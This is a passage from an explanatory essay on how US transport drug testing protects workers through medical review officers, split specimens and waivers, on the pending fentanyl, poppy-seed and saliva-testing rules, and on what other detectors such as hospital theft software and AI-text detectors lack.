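- Only the worker, the officer and the company's designated representative may know about the result or the reason for the removal.
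- If the officer clears the worker or cancels the test, the worker returns to duty immediately, and the employer keeps no identifiable record of the laboratory positive.

The agency may grant the waiver only if it finds a high probability that the arrangement will improve safety and protect workers' interests, and it can revoke the waiver at once if the employer fails to protect them.

Under the decision rule used earlier for suspensions, the general ban can make sense even though officers uphold most laboratory positives. Suppose wrongly removing a driver for five days costs the driver $1,000 in pay and does another $200 of harm through gossip and worry, while leaving a driver who uses drugs at work in place for those days adds a one in 100,000 chance of a $10 million crash, an expected cost of $100. Removal is then justified only if the chance of a real violation is above 1,200/1,300, or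 92%. Officers upheld 85% to 91% of laboratory positives, just below that threshold, and only 18% of those for amphetamines.

Removal is easier to justify in a more dangerous job. If the expected cost of leaving a pilot at work were $10,000, the threshold would fall to about 11%, and even an amphetamine positive would justify removal. This is a good reason to allow waivers. The requirement to keep paying the worker shifts the cost of the lost wages to the employer that asked for the removal, which gives the employer a reason to want a quick review.

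An employer doesn't need a waiver to remove someone because of an accident or a supervisor's reasonable suspicion. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2001) explains in its guidance that the event itself triggers the removal, whereas removing workers while they await a random test's result would be inappropriate because nothing has happened to justify it. Test results support this distinction. In private employers' tests from early 2011, 3.7% of workers tested after an accident were positive for hydrocodone, compared with 0.85% of job applicants, according to data the laboratory company Quest presented to SAMHSA's advisory board. These were results before medical review, and they don't prove that the drug caused any of the accidents.

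Once the officer verifies a positive result, the employer must immediately remove the worker from safety-sensitive duties, without waiting for a second laboratory to test the split specimen. By then two chemical tests have agreed and the worker has had a chance to explain, so the probability of a violation should be well above the threshold. Waiting would also let every worker who failed delay removal by several days by requesting another test.

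The split-specimen test is a review after action, because a worker is already off the job by the time the second laboratory discovers the first one's mistake. Part 40 guarantees workers full pay during a stand-down under a waiver, but not while they wait for the second laboratory's result.

### Fentanyl, poppy seeds and saliva

Transport workers don't have to take a test for fentanyl. The Department of Transportation proposed adding it in September 2025, after the health department had added it to the panel for federal employees. The change was still a proposal as of September 2026, according to DISA's *The Fentanyl Crisis Hits the Workplace*. A driver who uses only fentanyl can therefore pass every stage, because the first screen doesn't cover the drug and neither the second test nor the medical reviewer can correct that omission.

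The same proposal would change how officers review results for morphine and codeine, which eating poppy seeds can leave in urine. At present, if the level of either is between 2,000 and 15,000 nanograms per millilitre, the officer must find clinical evidence of illegal use, such as needle marks, before upholding the result. (A test that finds 6-acetylmorphine, a marker of heroin, is positive without such evidence.) At 15,000 or above, the worker must provide a medical explanation. The department wants to raise the morphine cutoff to 4,000 and drop the clinical examination.

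The health department has concluded that nobody would exceed 4,000 by eating a realistic amount of poppy seeds. Volunteers had to eat at least 15 grams of raw or unwashed seeds to exceed it, which they described as barely tolerable. Officers also told the U.S. Department of Transportation that they struggle to find doctors for the examinations, and that most examinations end with a negative result.

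The department counted about 1,782 tests in 2023 with morphine between 2,000 and 15,000. The higher cutoff would make 899 of these negative. Workers with the other 883 results would no longer get an examination and would have to prove a medical explanation instead. If most of them would have passed the examination, the change will create many more verified positives. The department's figures don't show whether the examinations were clearing innocent people or missing drug users who had no needle marks, so it is unclear whether this would be an improvement.

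Saliva testing, called oral fluid testing in the rules, has taken even longer. The department authorised it in 2023, but employers can't use it until the health department has certified at least two laboratories, one for the first test and a different one for the split specimen. As of May 2026, the health department had certified none (Federal Register, 2026). In October the Food and Drug Administration exempted some of the test systems from a premarket requirement that had held up the method (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *FDA action clears major hurdle for DOT oral fluid drug testing*). A month later, trucking companies still couldn't use saliva testing for federally required tests (Lockridge, 2026, *Drug-Testing Changes Keep Trucking Waiting*).

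Because the department requires two laboratories, saliva tests aren't available, and some workers must now urinate in front of an observer. Being watched while giving saliva would cause them little embarrassment. The department could have allowed employers to begin with one laboratory, but workers would then have had no independent way to challenge a positive result.

### What the checks cannot fix

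A positive result shows that someone took a drug, not that they were impaired at work. This matters most for marijuana, which accounted for about 70% of verified positives in the private employers' tests that SAMHSA and its partners studied. The urine test detects a breakdown product that can remain in a regular user's body for weeks. A driver who smoked marijuana legally under state law on Saturday may be sober on Wednesday and still fail, and the officer can't accept a state medical marijuana card as an explanation. Saliva tests would be better evidence of recent use, because they detect the active drug and have a shorter detection window, but they don't measure impairment either.

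Review can also clear an unsafe driver, because someone with a valid prescription can get a verified negative while being too drowsy to drive safely. In such cases the medical review officer may warn the employer about a safety risk, which makes the outcome less confidential.

Some true explanations are impossible to prove. A medical review officer is not allowed to accept a claim that the worker swallowed a drug unknowingly or breathed in someone else's smoke, because any drug user could say the same. This leaves a worker who unknowingly ate a friend's marijuana cake with no defence, and testing the split specimen will only confirm that the drug is there.

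Health problems can also count against workers before anyone tests for drugs. If a worker can't produce enough urine within three hours and a doctor finds no medical reason, the employer may treat the failure as a refusal, which has much the same consequences as a positive result. A laboratory may also mistake a worker's unusual urine for a fake specimen. In September 2026 the department asked for comments on a petition for additional medical review in both situations, according to Garner-Bunch's *USDOT seeks public input on proposed changes to drug-testing procedures* (2026).

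Laboratories also make mistakes. The rules let an officer change a verified result after learning of a paperwork mix-up or a false positive at the laboratory (J. J. Keller, *May the MRO change a verified drug test result?*, 2024), but somebody has to discover the mistake first. Large transport employers had to send laboratories planted specimens whose contents they already knew, until the department dropped that requirement in its 2017 rule. The change saved employers money but removed one direct way to measure errors.

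The review officer isn't fully independent either. The rules describe the officer as an "independent and impartial gatekeeper", as quoted in US Drug Test Centers' *Why should you have a medical review officer*, but employers choose and pay their officers. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *49 C.F.R. Subpart G* bars employers from retaliating against an officer for discussing testing problems with the department. That protection is narrower than the EU's for platform employees who overrule software. An employer who dislikes an officer's decisions could hire another one, although officers have less room for favours because they must follow detailed federal rules.

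### What other detectors lack

Workplace drug testing has a sample that can be tested again, a more accurate reference test and a reviewer outside the organisation. Few of the other detectors have all three.

| Detector | Evidence kept for a second look | Reference test | Usual reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport drug test | Sealed second bottle | Mass spectrometry | Doctor, before the employer learns the result |
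| Hospital theft software | Cabinet and patient records | None for most thefts | Hospital staff |
| Uber's fraud alerts | Trip records | None | Uber employees, if anyone |
| AI-text detector | The text and sometimes drafts | None | Client, editor or agent |
| Comparison of deaths with shifts | Medical records, sometimes blood | Toxicology for some poisons | Hospital managers, then outside experts |

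Keeping the evidence is not enough without a better way to examine it. A publisher has the whole suspect manuscript and can run it through any number of detectors, but they all analyse the same words.

Hospitals could keep the syringes that staff return as leftover fentanyl and use them as a reference test for whether someone replaced the drug with salt water. A laboratory can tell the two apart, and half of each sample could stay sealed in case the nurse disputes the result. The test couldn't show who had swapped the drug if several people had handled the syringe, and it would miss a nurse who took a dose she had charted as given.

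Other parts of the transport system don't depend on chemistry and could also be used elsewhere. A hospital could have a pharmacist from another site check an alert about a nurse before her manager learns her name. If the hospital had to keep her away from controlled drugs during the investigation, it could continue to pay her, limit the restriction to five days, and delete the alert from her file if the pharmacist cleared her.
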